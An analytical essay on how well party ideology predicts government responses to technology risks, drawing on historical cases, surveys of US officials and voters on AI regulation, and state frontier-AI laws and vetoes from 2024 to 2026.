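Trump's order restricting gain-of-function research seems consistent with Republican ideology, unless that ideology means leaving technology alone. Someone who expected him to remove restrictions on science, as officials had in 2017, would have been wrong. But the order mostly withheld public money, which is an easy way for an opponent of big government to restrict research. It also fitted the party's distrust of China and of public health experts after the pandemic. Republican senators had proposed bills against gain-of-function research, and in 2023 Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, signed a state ban on some of it.

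By 2025, party was therefore a good predictor if the forecaster used the party's recent position on this research rather than its general view of regulation. DeSantis or another Republican president would very likely have issued a similar order, though the details could have differed. The order's direction was a poor guide to how quickly officials would carry it out, and they missed its deadlines for a new research policy and for revised rules on screening DNA purchases.

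### Where ideology predicted well

George W. Bush's policy on embryonic stem cells is a clearer case of ideology predicting a government's response. Scientists hoped that these cells would lead to new treatments, but obtaining them destroyed human embryos, which many of Bush's religious supporters regarded as killing. In the 2000 campaign, Bush opposed federal funding for research that destroyed embryos. When he took office, he had to decide whether to allow a Clinton-era plan to fund the research. Some Republicans, including his health secretary, Tommy Thompson, favoured funding, and Bush spent months consulting scientists and ethicists.

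In August 2001, George W. Bush limited federal funding for embryonic stem cell research to cells from embryos that had already been destroyed. This was a little more permissive than his supporters had hoped, but it went in the direction his ideology suggested. Congress passed bills to loosen the policy in 2006 and 2007, and Bush vetoed both, the first in July 2006 with the first veto of his presidency. Barack Obama lifted the restriction within two months of taking office.

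Federal climate policy has followed party even more regularly, moving in the expected direction all five times the presidency has changed parties since 2000. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, an emissions-cutting agreement that Bill Clinton's administration had signed. Obama introduced limits on emissions and joined the Paris climate agreement. Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined on his first day in office, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal on the first day of his second term. If policy had been equally likely to move in either direction each time, the chance of all five moves matching the president's party would have been 1 in 32.

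George W. Bush's ideology predicted his policy on carbon dioxide better than his campaign promise did. In 2000 he pledged to limit emissions from power stations, but he abandoned the pledge in March 2001, against the wishes of his EPA administrator.

Yet a different Republican might have broken both patterns. John McCain, whom Bush beat for the nomination in 2000, sponsored a bill in 2003 to cap greenhouse gas emissions and voted in 2006 for the stem cell bill that Bush vetoed. Ideology could predict Bush's decisions well partly because Republican voters had chosen him over McCain. By 2017 the choice of leader probably mattered less, at least on climate. Twenty-two Republican senators urged Trump to leave the Paris agreement, and a Republican president who stayed in would have had to defy much of the party.

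### Why reversals are overrepresented

Four surprising cases and two expected ones do not show that ideology usually fails to predict how governments respond, because people are more likely to remember and write about surprising cases. For example, few books describe a conservative government that read a warning and decided not to regulate.

Suppose ideology correctly predicts the direction of 170 out of 200 decisions, and historians cover half of the 30 surprises but only one in twenty of the expected decisions. Their books would contain 15 surprises and 8 or 9 expected decisions, so a reader would conclude that ideology fails to predict nearly two-thirds of decisions, when it fails to predict 15 per cent.

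A fair test would need a representative sample of warnings, as a reader of Schubert's post on sleepwalk bias pointed out. It would also need a record of every response, including decisions to do nothing. Without such a sample, the cases can show how a leader comes to depart from ideology, but not how often this happens.

Historians can also overstate a leader's importance by focusing on the moment of decision. Reagan's signature settled the American position, but scientists, economists and the threat of lawsuits had already changed his options. In the gain-of-function case, the Republican Party moved before the president did, and almost any Republican president could have signed the order. Forecasters have to separate the leader's influence from the circumstances in the same way when they look at Trump's orders on AI or governors' vetoes of AI bills.

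### The "Nixon to China" argument

In February 1972 Nixon visited communist China, which the United States had refused to recognise for more than twenty years. The phrase "only Nixon could go to China" means that his anti-communist record protected him from the charge of weakness that a Democrat would have faced. If this is right, a leader's ideology sometimes makes it easier to reverse a policy.

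The economists Alex Cukierman and Mariano Tommasi turned this idea into a formal model in 1998. Voters know less than the leader about whether a policy is necessary, so they try to judge from who proposes it. Suppose voters think there is a 30 per cent chance that a technology is dangerous enough to need strict rules. A leader who likes regulation would propose those rules whenever they are needed, and 60 per cent of the time when they aren't. A leader who dislikes regulation would propose them half the time when they are needed, and only 5 per cent of the time when they aren't.

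| Leader proposing strict rules | Chance of making the proposal | Chance the rules are needed, given the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Likes regulation | 72% | 42% |
| Dislikes regulation | 18.5% | 81% |

The figures in the last column come from Bayes' rule. For the leader who dislikes regulation, the chance that the rules are needed and proposed is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the chance that they are proposed but not needed is 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. The total chance that this leader proposes the rules is therefore 0.15 + 0.035 = 0.185, and the chance that they are needed when proposed is 0.15 / 0.185, or 81 per cent.

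Voters have good reason to trust a proposal more when it goes against the leader's ideology. Such proposals are much less likely, so this doesn't change the usual forecast of which direction a leader will take. But when a leader does reverse direction, the policy will probably meet less opposition and last longer.

In Germany, the centre-left passed the first nuclear phase-out over conservative opposition, and conservatives weakened it as soon as they could. The later phase-out under Merkel, a conservative, had support from both sides, and the last reactors closed in April 2023, only months later than planned. In the United States, the Senate approved Reagan's ozone treaty, the Montreal Protocol, by 83 votes to none. A Democratic president might also have won that vote, since the evidence was strong and industry opposition had weakened, but would have found it harder to win over conservatives.

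However, Reagan did not use his reputation to win over the public. The White House deliberately kept quiet about his decision to overrule the cabinet members who opposed strong controls on CFCs, possibly because the decision conflicted with his belief in small government. His advantage came less from persuading voters than from having few organised opponents, since Democrats already wanted controls and the Republicans most likely to fight them worked for him.

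The argument also requires voters to know where a leader stands. Nixon had spent more than twenty years opposing communism before he flew to Beijing. Few leaders have a record on a new technology, so voters have little reason to be surprised by a proposal or to trust it more because of who makes it.

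## What politicians and voters say about regulating AI

Few leaders have a long record on AI, but American politicians and voters have been answering questions about it for several years. In 2021, Democratic and Republican state legislators were about equally worried about AI, though they already tended to want different kinds of rules. By 2026, most members of Congress who had said much about AI leaned the same way as their party, but voters were less divided.

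### State legislators before ChatGPT

In December 2021, Jacobson and colleagues emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators. Only 129, or about 2 per cent, took part. They came from 44 states and were fairly typical of state legislators, except that 65 per cent were Republicans, compared with 54 per cent of all state legislators. None came from California or Texas, and the respondents were probably more interested in AI than other legislators.

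The parties largely agreed about the problem. 65 per cent of legislators wanted to start regulating AI immediately rather than wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Asked to choose between two statements, 76 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than easy to address.

Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about the remedy than about the risks. Among Democrats, 67 per cent chose formal government regulation, compared with only 38 per cent of Republicans. Most other Republicans preferred looser oversight, and 8 per cent wanted the industry to regulate itself. The sample contained only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 12 to 46 points. The measure of agreement about risks is just as imprecise, and a real difference of 20 points could have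 gone undetected.

Party also mattered more for some uses of AI than for others. Among Democrats, 51 per cent thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, compared with 18 per cent of Republicans. For autonomous weapons the figures were 65 and 29 per cent. Policing and defence had divided the parties long before AI. They hardly differed on the software that recommends posts on social media or on self-driving cars, which had not been a partisan issue.

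### How an AI bill becomes partisan

Jacobson and colleagues also studied how four AI laws passed in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022. They identified four partisan triggers, features of a debate that prompt legislators to take their party's usual side. These are how supporters define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which policy area the bill falls into.

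Idaho's law covers software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Supporters of the bill first argued that the software could be racially biased, and the original text required proof that it was not. When other legislators disputed this, the Republican sponsor argued instead that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. Supporters dropped the requirement on bias and kept one that opened the software's workings to the public. Idaho's Republican-dominated legislature then passed the bill unanimously.

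In Illinois, support for regulating AI in hiring depended on the policy tool. In 2019, both parties supported a law requiring employers to tell job applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity if they relied only on AI to choose people for in-person interviews. A small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against the amendment, even though it had no enforcement provisions.

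Colorado's two laws show how witnesses can affect whether a vote is partisan. In 2021 the state required insurers to test their use of AI for discrimination and report the results. Fourteen witnesses from insurance and business opposed the bill or wanted major changes, and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and legislators split along party lines. In 2022 Colorado paused new purchases of facial recognition systems by police and public schools. Six academics spoke or wrote in favour, only two witnesses opposed the bill, and it won votes from Republicans, including some who had argued loudly against the insurance bill. The 2022 law was stricter, so strictness did not determine how partisan the vote was.

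The facial recognition bill is also an example of what Jacobson and colleagues call subsystem shopping. A policy subsystem is the set of committees, lobbyists and experts that regularly deals with a subject such as policing or schools. AI doesn't clearly belong to any of them, so supporters of a bill can choose the one where it will meet the least resistance. A bill about police technology would normally divide the parties, but Colorado's also covered schools. In Idaho, supporters presented their bill as a measure on government use of AI rather than on criminal justice. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) described a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, and this interested some legislators who had opposed the bill.

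Businesses can also push Republicans towards regulation. Companies that sell bail insurance lose customers if courts use software to release more defendants without bail, and their trade association helped write the Idaho bill. A forecaster who assumes that Republicans will side with business still needs to know which businesses a technology threatens.

These cases probably overstate how well the parties cooperated. The researchers studied only laws that passed, so they missed any bills that failed because the parties disagreed. They also suspect that some of the agreement was shallow. Republicans may have accepted weak rules to prevent stronger ones, and Democrats may have accepted them as a first step. A bipartisan vote for a disclosure rule is therefore poor evidence that both parties would support a binding limit on what developers can build.

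### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports a survey of 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and a separate sample of 504 a year later, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. The share who agreed that government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent. Support rose from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats and from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans, which halved the gap from 32 points to 16. However, the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, so the parties may not have converged.

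Officials also rated particular policies on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers used a regression to estimate the effect of party after controlling for age, education, local voting and other differences. They scored Democrats 0, independents 1 and Republicans 2, so the estimated gap between Democrats and Republicans is twice the published coefficient. The table gives this gap for some of the policies.

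| Policy | How much more Democrats supported it, in points on the scale |
|---|---|
| Stricter data privacy rules | No significant difference |
| Retraining for people who lose jobs to AI | 0.56 |
| Rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair | 0.61 |
| Government regulation of AI in general | 0.73 |
| Bias audits of AI used in hiring | 0.77 |
| Higher corporate income taxes | 1.32 |
| Universal basic income | 1.72 |

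The widest gaps were over taxes and welfare, which the parties had argued about for decades. This fits the idea of partisan triggers, because a proposal about AI seems to divide officials most when it resembles an old dispute.

Average support for regulating AI rose by 0.37 points in the year between the two surveys, about half the gap between the parties. Events that year seem to have caused the rise, though ChatGPT may not have been the only cause.

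Officials from the two parties disagreed much less about what AI would do than about what the government should do. Republicans were a little more pessimistic about AI's effects on physical health and quality of life, but the parties did not differ significantly on most other questions. For instance, a majority of officials expected AI to make war between great powers more likely, and that view did not vary significantly by party.

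### Congress in 2026

In 2024, House leaders appointed a task force on AI with twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats, and all 24 backed its 85 recommendations. By June 2026 the parties were more divided, according to a database that Anusha Mathur compiled for NOTUS, a Washington news outlet. Mathur classified 256 members of Congress as generally positive about AI, generally critical, or mixed, based on their public statements and proposed bills. Nearly 70 per cent of Republicans were positive and nearly 60 per cent of Democrats were critical. Fewer than 15 per cent of either party took the view most common in the other party.

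Mathur called the method "inherently subjective" and warned that a few comments may not capture a member's full view. Very few members support or oppose AI unconditionally, and Congress still passes some AI measures almost unanimously. The database covers less than half of Congress, and members who have said little about AI may be less partisan about it than those who have said enough to be classified.

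Mathur emailed every member to check the classifications. Staff for several Democrats objected that "critical" was too simple, and the final version has about a dozen fewer Democrats in that category, which lowered their share from about 69 per cent of Democrats to 60. Dave Min, a California Democrat, had warned of "a revolution on our hands" if Congress didn't prepare for AI's effects. After Mathur's email, Min sent a statement that also praised AI's "tremendous innovation", and Mathur reclassified him as mixed. Only one Republican office asked for a change, from mixed to very positive.

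Republicans seemed comfortable with their party's position, while some Democrats were wary of looking hostile to AI. The industry's political spending may be one reason. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Mathur that the AI industry was spending heavily on the 2026 elections and that this affects members of Congress.

Members of both parties thought President Trump had influenced the debate. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, said that Trump's hands-off approach at the start of his term "really set things back in Congress". Vince Fong, a California Republican, called Trump the strongest voice on why America needed to lead in AI. These accounts are consistent with a partisan cue, but lobbying and public worry about AI were growing at the same time, so Trump may not be the main cause of the split.

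### Voters

Voters' views have not changed in the same way. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults in June 2025, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021, but their concern fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025. Among Democrats it rose from 31 per cent in 2021 to 51 per cent in 2025. For several years, a prediction based on the parties' general attitudes to regulation would have been wrong about which party's voters were more worried.

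Voters did disagree about who should regulate AI. In another Pew survey, from March 2025, 54 per cent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate it effectively, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats. The pattern reversed for the European Union, which 54 per cent of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted. Trump had just returned to office, so many people may have been judging the president rather than regulation itself. That could also help explain why more Republicans than Democrats favoured regulating AI in Vanderbilt University polling mentioned in Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026).

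In a poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, however, 76 per cent of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 54 per cent of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Only 8 per cent of all adults thought it was developing too slowly. Comparing this poll with Pew's earlier one does not show that voters had moved apart since 2025, because Pew asked about concern rather than speed.

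Republican and Democratic voters gave similar answers on whether the government should prioritize keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats about the environment. Twenty-three per cent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither.

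The next table shows how well party predicts views within each group. It gives the amount by which a forecaster guessing each person's answer could lower the Brier score by using the rate for that person's party instead of the rate for everyone. The calculation leaves out independents and assumes equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans in every group.

| Group and view | Democrats | Republicans | Reduction in Brier score |
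|---|---|---|---|
| State legislators, 2021–22: want formal regulation | 67% | 38% | 8% |
| Local officials, 2022: government should regulate AI | 75% | 43% | 11% |
| Local officials, 2023: government should regulate AI | 84% | 68% | 4% |
| Members of Congress, June 2026: critical of AI | About 60% | About 15% | 22% |
| Voters, June 2025: more concerned than excited | 51% | 50% | 0% |
| Voters, September 2026: AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 5% |

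The rows come from different questions, so they don't show a trend. The figure for Congress may be too high, because Mathur was judging politicians whose party was public knowledge. Even in Congress, though, knowing a member's party leaves most of the uncertainty about their views on regulating AI. Knowing a voter's party removes almost none of it, so a Republican member who votes to restrict AI would not necessarily be defying Republican voters.

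### Divisions within the parties

In September 2026, a senior researcher at Anthropic estimated a roughly 10 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) describes how, after Trump dismissed such fears as a "hoax", more than a dozen Republican members of Congress told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina said, "It's not a hoax". Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana worried that AI systems could become something like an independent species that no longer works for people. Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's view "the least popular position in America".

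Some of these Republicans usually supported Trump, which makes their disagreement more informative. But the dozen or so who disagreed were a small share of the roughly 270 Republicans in Congress. House Speaker Mike Johnson defended Trump, saying the president had only meant that people would not all be dead in ten years. A few days later, Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reported that Republicans were dismissing the warnings as a money grab by AI companies. Distrust of those companies could therefore lead a Republican either to want tighter rules or to ignore the warnings.

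John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was the most powerful Republican to support new rules. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reports that he said guardrails for frontier models "make sense to me", while urging a "light touch". He was also working with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, to reintroduce a bill that would require frontier developers to guard against catastrophic risks and submit to federal oversight. These binding requirements went further than his call for a light touch might suggest.

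Thune had worked on AI legislation for years and had once chaired the Senate committee responsible for it, so his position was probably not just a reaction to that month's alarm. A forecaster could have learned more from his record than from his party. But his support did not quickly produce a law. The House left Washington that week and did not plan to return until after the November elections.

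Republicans also had electoral reasons to worry about opposing regulation. A party strategist warned Republican leaders in a December memo that banning AI regulation could be risky before the 2026 midterms, according to NOTUS. In October, Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026), citing Politico, said that a populist campaign against AI by Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri was exposing a split in the party.

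Democrats disagreed among themselves too, but mainly about how to regulate. In June 2026, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a draft bill to regulate AI nationally. It would preempt, or override, state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that a commission of House Democrats rejected the draft the same day because it did "not meet the enormity of the moment". The country's main trade union federation, the ACLU and an AI safety group also opposed the preemption. The draft lacked full Republican support too, because the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, favoured preemption but wanted the bill to come from another Republican's committee.

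Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, went much further and proposed that the federal government take a 50 per cent stake in major AI companies. Trump said he would discuss government stakes with the companies, even though Republicans would be expected to like this proposal least. Party predicted well whether Democrats wanted regulation, but not whether they would accept a particular bill or who else might support it.

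### Whether these surveys measure concern about catastrophe

Most of these surveys measure general attitudes to AI or its regulation, which cover many separate subjects. The categories are so broad that, in Mathur's examples, Senator Mike Lee of Utah could count as positive for wanting easier permits for AI infrastructure, and Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon as critical for worrying about privacy. Neither position is much help in predicting whether the senator would require tests for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

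Suppose a scorecard gives legislators one point for supporting rules on each of five subjects: jobs, bias, children, data centres and catastrophic risk. A legislator who supports all but the rules on catastrophic risk scores 4. A colleague who supports only those rules scores 1 and looks like an opponent of regulation, even though only the colleague would vote for testing dangerous models.

Legislators also treat these subjects separately. According to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced one bill to protect children from chatbots and another to have the Department of Energy evaluate the risks of advanced AI. A member could easily support one bill without the other. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) reports that Republicans are split over copyright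 and over whether online platforms should be liable for harm to children. Neither dispute depends on how dangerous frontier models are.

Until mid-September 2026, much of the argument in Washington was about data centres and electricity bills, according to Kight and colleagues. In the same week that Republicans were disagreeing with Trump about extinction risk, the House passed a bill on data-centre electricity costs that did not address that risk. Even if the vote is counted as support for regulating AI, it does not show how members would respond to a warning of catastrophe.

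A few survey questions come closer to catastrophic risk, but their results differ on whether the parties disagree. State legislators split sharply by party over autonomous weapons, though their answers may partly reflect their views of the armed forces. Local officials showed no significant party difference on whether AI would make a great-power war more likely. About eight in ten voters, with similar shares in both parties, called it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. But voters could agree without weighing any tradeoffs, because the question did not mention any rule, any company that would have to obey it or any advantage that China might gain.

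Some members of Congress think about the danger directly. A news report posted by Rep. Min's office describes a meeting at which a lawmaker asked experts whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". When the debate turned to catastrophe in September, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries called for slower development, Thune supported guardrails and Johnson said "we may need to do something". They differed more over how strong the response should be than over its direction. A forecaster would learn more from a senator's position on the bill from Thune and Klobuchar than from a general label such as "critical" or "positive", and more still from a recorded vote on it.

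## AI laws passed, vetoed and blocked since 2024

A vote on a bill is a harder test of a politician's views than a survey answer, because the vote can cost companies money and opponents can bring it up at the next election. Most of the US evidence comes from the states, which have passed AI laws while Congress has argued about whether to let them.

### State AI laws from 2018 to 2022

*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) covers 181 AI bills that state legislatures considered between 2018 and 2022, 27 of which became law. The bills dealt with issues such as biased hiring software, insurance pricing and attracting AI companies. Parinandi said on the Niskanen Center's podcast that legislators treated AI as "a fairly normal policy problem" (Grossmann, 2025, *Making AI policy*).

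To explain which states acted, the researchers used event history analysis, as Adolph and colleagues did for governors' Covid-19 orders, but counted in years instead of days. (A second version keeps a state in the data after its first AI law, so that it can adopt more.) A logistic regression estimates how each characteristic of a state changes the odds of adoption in a given year:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b₁ × (Democrats control the whole government) + b₂ × (unemployment) + …

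Here p is the chance that the state adopts a law that year, and a positive b₁ would mean that full Democratic control raises that chance. The other characteristics included inflation, the size of the state's economy, the governor's party, the legislature's average ideology and Trump's vote share.

The economy predicted adoption best. States adopted fewer AI laws when unemployment or inflation was high, perhaps because legislators did not want voters to associate them with a technology that might destroy jobs. States with larger economies adopted somewhat more. The governor's party, the legislature's ideology and the Trump vote made no significant difference.

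Accounts of the study differ on whether full Democratic control of a state's government predicted adoption of AI policy. In the podcast interview, Parinandi described "a proclivity among states with unified democratic government to adopt AI policy", and the paper's introduction makes a similar statement. Other summaries report that party control did not explain adoption. The paper's results partly support both accounts. Democratic control was associated with adoption, but only at the 10 per cent significance level, meaning that chance alone would produce a result this strong up to one time in ten if there were no real relationship. Most political scientists require one in twenty. The relationship disappeared when the researchers looked at which states introduced AI bills instead of which adopted them.

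Even the 10 per cent figure is generous, because the model contains four measures of a state's politics. If none of them mattered and they were independent, there would be a 34 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁴) that at least one would pass the 10 per cent test. But the four overlap heavily. A state with full Democratic control always has a Democratic governor and usually a liberal legislature, so a model that holds those fixed may leave little for Democratic control to explain. With only 27 laws to study, a real but modest party effect could easily produce a result this weak. The study is best read as weak evidence that Democratic states adopted more AI laws.

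It found much stronger evidence about individual legislators. It covered more than 1,700 votes from 32 final roll calls and divided the bills into those that protected consumers and the rest, most of which promoted economic development. On consumer protection bills, a Democrat had a 99.8 per cent chance of voting yes and a Republican an 84 per cent chance. On the other bills, party made no clear difference.

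Most Republicans voted for these consumer protection bills too. In a chamber split evenly between the parties, a forecaster who used each party's rate of support instead of the overall rate would lower their Brier score for individual votes by about 8 per cent. The gap between the parties in support for AI bills in general is probably wider, because leaders rarely hold a final vote they expect to lose. The gap was also growing. Early AI votes divided the parties less than other votes did, but by the last year of the data they divided them more than the average vote.

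### One governor, two decisions

On 29 September 2024 Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risk. Exactly a year later he signed another. Scott Wiener, a Democratic legislator, wrote both bills, and Democrats controlled the legislature throughout.

The first bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut their models down. The state attorney general could have held them liable if a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Companies that rented out computing power for training would also have had duties, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the system.

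Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, although party alone would have suggested he would sign it. The Assembly had passed the bill 41 to 9, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. But Democrats outside the legislature were split. Nancy Pelosi and several other members of Congress from California opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, who was campaigning for Trump, supported it.

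Newsom objected that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. That objection can't fully explain why he vetoed this bill but signed SB 53 a year later, since SB 53 also covers only the largest models and puts its main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

SB 53 requires much less than SB 1047. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. They don't need an outside audit or a means of shutting a model down, and the law creates no new liability for harm caused by a model. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, the fine for a first violation that caused harm could have been up to 10 per cent of the cost of the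 computing power used to train the model, or about $10 million for the cheapest model covered.

California's dependence on the AI industry seems to account for much of this. The California Governor's Office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) points out that the state is home to "32 of the world's 50 leading" AI companies. The state's Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) thanked Newsom and said the bill would have put California's place as a hub of innovation at "tremendous risk". The Governor's Office promoted the industry in the title of its later announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

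Yet the companies were also in California in 2025, so their location alone can't explain why Newsom went from a veto to a signature. The main change was in the bill. Newsom, as governor of a state full of AI companies, may have been willing to accept disclosure but not liability. That fits KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, although the industry was divided over the bill, SB 53. Anthropic endorsed it, but some of the biggest technology companies spent millions on a last attempt to stop it, according to GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*.

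Evidence may also have played a part. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to study frontier AI, and in June 2025 they recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, all of which SB 53 includes. But Newsom chose the experts and had already vetoed the stronger bill, so their report may have helped him defend a decision he was ready to make anyway.

### New York and Illinois

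New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. As passed, the bill barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor, signed it that December, but only after legislative leaders agreed to amend it to resemble SB 53 much more closely. The amendments removed the ban on releasing risky models and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Under the amended law, which takes effect in January 2027, developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

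Hochul and Newsom acted more alike than her signature and his veto suggest. Both received a strong bill from a legislature run by their own party, and both ended up with a weaker law. New York governors often sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it the following year. A California governor has to sign or veto a bill as it stands, so Wiener had to start again with a new one. To predict whether each governor would sign the first bill, a forecaster would have needed to know this difference in procedure, which has nothing to do with ideology.

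Two governors weakened their party's bills, which also makes Newsom's personality a less convincing explanation of the California veto. Governors answer for a whole state's economy, while legislators can support a safety bill without getting much of the blame if a company leaves.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law is similar to California's but also requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. It was the first state law to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

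| Bill | Decision | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed, September 2024 | Safety plan, yearly audit, ability to shut a model down, liability for harm |
| SB 53, California | Signed, September 2025 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days |
| RAISE Act, New York | Signed after a deal to weaken it, December 2025 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
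| SB 315, Illinois | Signed, July 2026 | Similar to SB 53, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |

Few frontier developers have their headquarters in Illinois, so the state had less to lose from stricter rules. Industry location could therefore explain the audits, but timing could explain them just as well, because much changed between late 2025 and July 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a model because of its hacking ability, which may have made audits look more reasonable. By then developers were also complying with California's law, which made a second, similar law easier for them to accept.

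### Republican-led states

Republican states have passed many AI laws, but most address harms other than catastrophic risks. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, bans developing or deploying AI with the intention of encouraging suicide or crime, discriminating unlawfully or producing child sexual abuse material. It also bans government agencies from using AI to give citizens social scores. An earlier draft, closer to a Colorado law on automated decisions, would have put much broader duties on businesses. The final law doesn't require developers to assess whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

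Utah acted before most Democratic states. In 2024 it began requiring some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI, and in 2025 it added rules for mental health chatbots. In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, proposed requiring frontier developers to publish plans for protecting public safety and children, which is close to what SB 53 requires. The White House opposed the bill, and it stalled.

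In Florida, Republican governor Ron DeSantis asked for an "AI bill of rights" that included parental controls over children's use of chatbots. The state Senate passed a version during the 2026 regular session, but the House, which also had a Republican majority, did not take it up. House leaders preferred to leave AI to the federal government. DeSantis wanted more regulation than House Republicans did, whereas the governors of California and New York wanted less than their own parties' legislators.

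The parties appear to differ on frontier risk. At the start of 2025, Democrats had full control of 15 state governments and Republicans of 23. If California, New York and Illinois are the only states with frontier safety laws, all three laws come from states Democrats controlled. If party made no difference, the chance of all three coming from Democratic states would be (15 × 14 × 13) ÷ (38 × 37 × 36), or about 5 per cent. Party therefore probably matters, but three laws are very little evidence, and New York and Illinois may both have copied California.

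Full Democratic control was still a poor predictor of whether a state would act, since 12 of the 15 states had no such law. Predicting with certainty that every Democratic state would pass one and no Republican state would gives a Brier score of 0.32. Giving every state the overall rate of 8 per cent scores 0.07, and using the exact rate for each party lowers that only to 0.06.

Democrats' interest in AI investment may help explain why so few of them acted. Parinandi told Grossmann that there was "a lot more hesitancy among Democrats" to regulate AI as states competed for data centres. The example was Josh Shapiro, Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, who had talked about leaving a multistate electricity market to secure power for data centres. Party predicts laws on other AI harms even less well. Texas and Utah both passed such laws, and the type of harm seems to matter more than which party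 governs.

### The 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's main tax and spending bill by one vote. The bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws on AI. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

Every Democrat and 52 of the 53 Republicans in the Senate voted to remove the moratorium, so that vote alone shows almost no party difference. But almost every House Republican had just voted for a bill that contained it, and Republicans in the two chambers probably did not disagree that much. House members were voting on a large package of tax cuts that included the moratorium, while senators voted on the moratorium by itself.

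The Senate tally also doesn't show how many Republicans wanted to keep the ban. Democrats and allied independents had 47 votes, so they needed only four Republicans to win. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations, had been negotiating a weaker, five-year version with Ted Cruz of Texas, the ban's main supporter. When Blackburn abandoned the deal and sponsored the amendment to remove the ban, it became clear that the ban would fail, and Cruz also voted to remove it. By then, a vote to keep it would only have given a future opponent material for an advertisement about protecting AI companies.

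The Senate's 99–1 vote to remove the moratorium is good evidence that at least a few Republican senators opposed it, but very poor evidence of what the other Republicans thought. Any number of Republican opponents from four upwards could have produced the same result once the losing side gave up. If, hypothetically, only 15 of the 53 Republicans had opposed the moratorium and everyone had voted sincerely, support for removing it would have been 100 per cent among Democrats and 28 per cent among Republicans, a gap of 72 points. The recorded gap was 2 points.

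Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep the moratorium. His vote did not mean he was indifferent to the danger, since in September 2026 he rejected Trump's claim that AI risk was a hoax.

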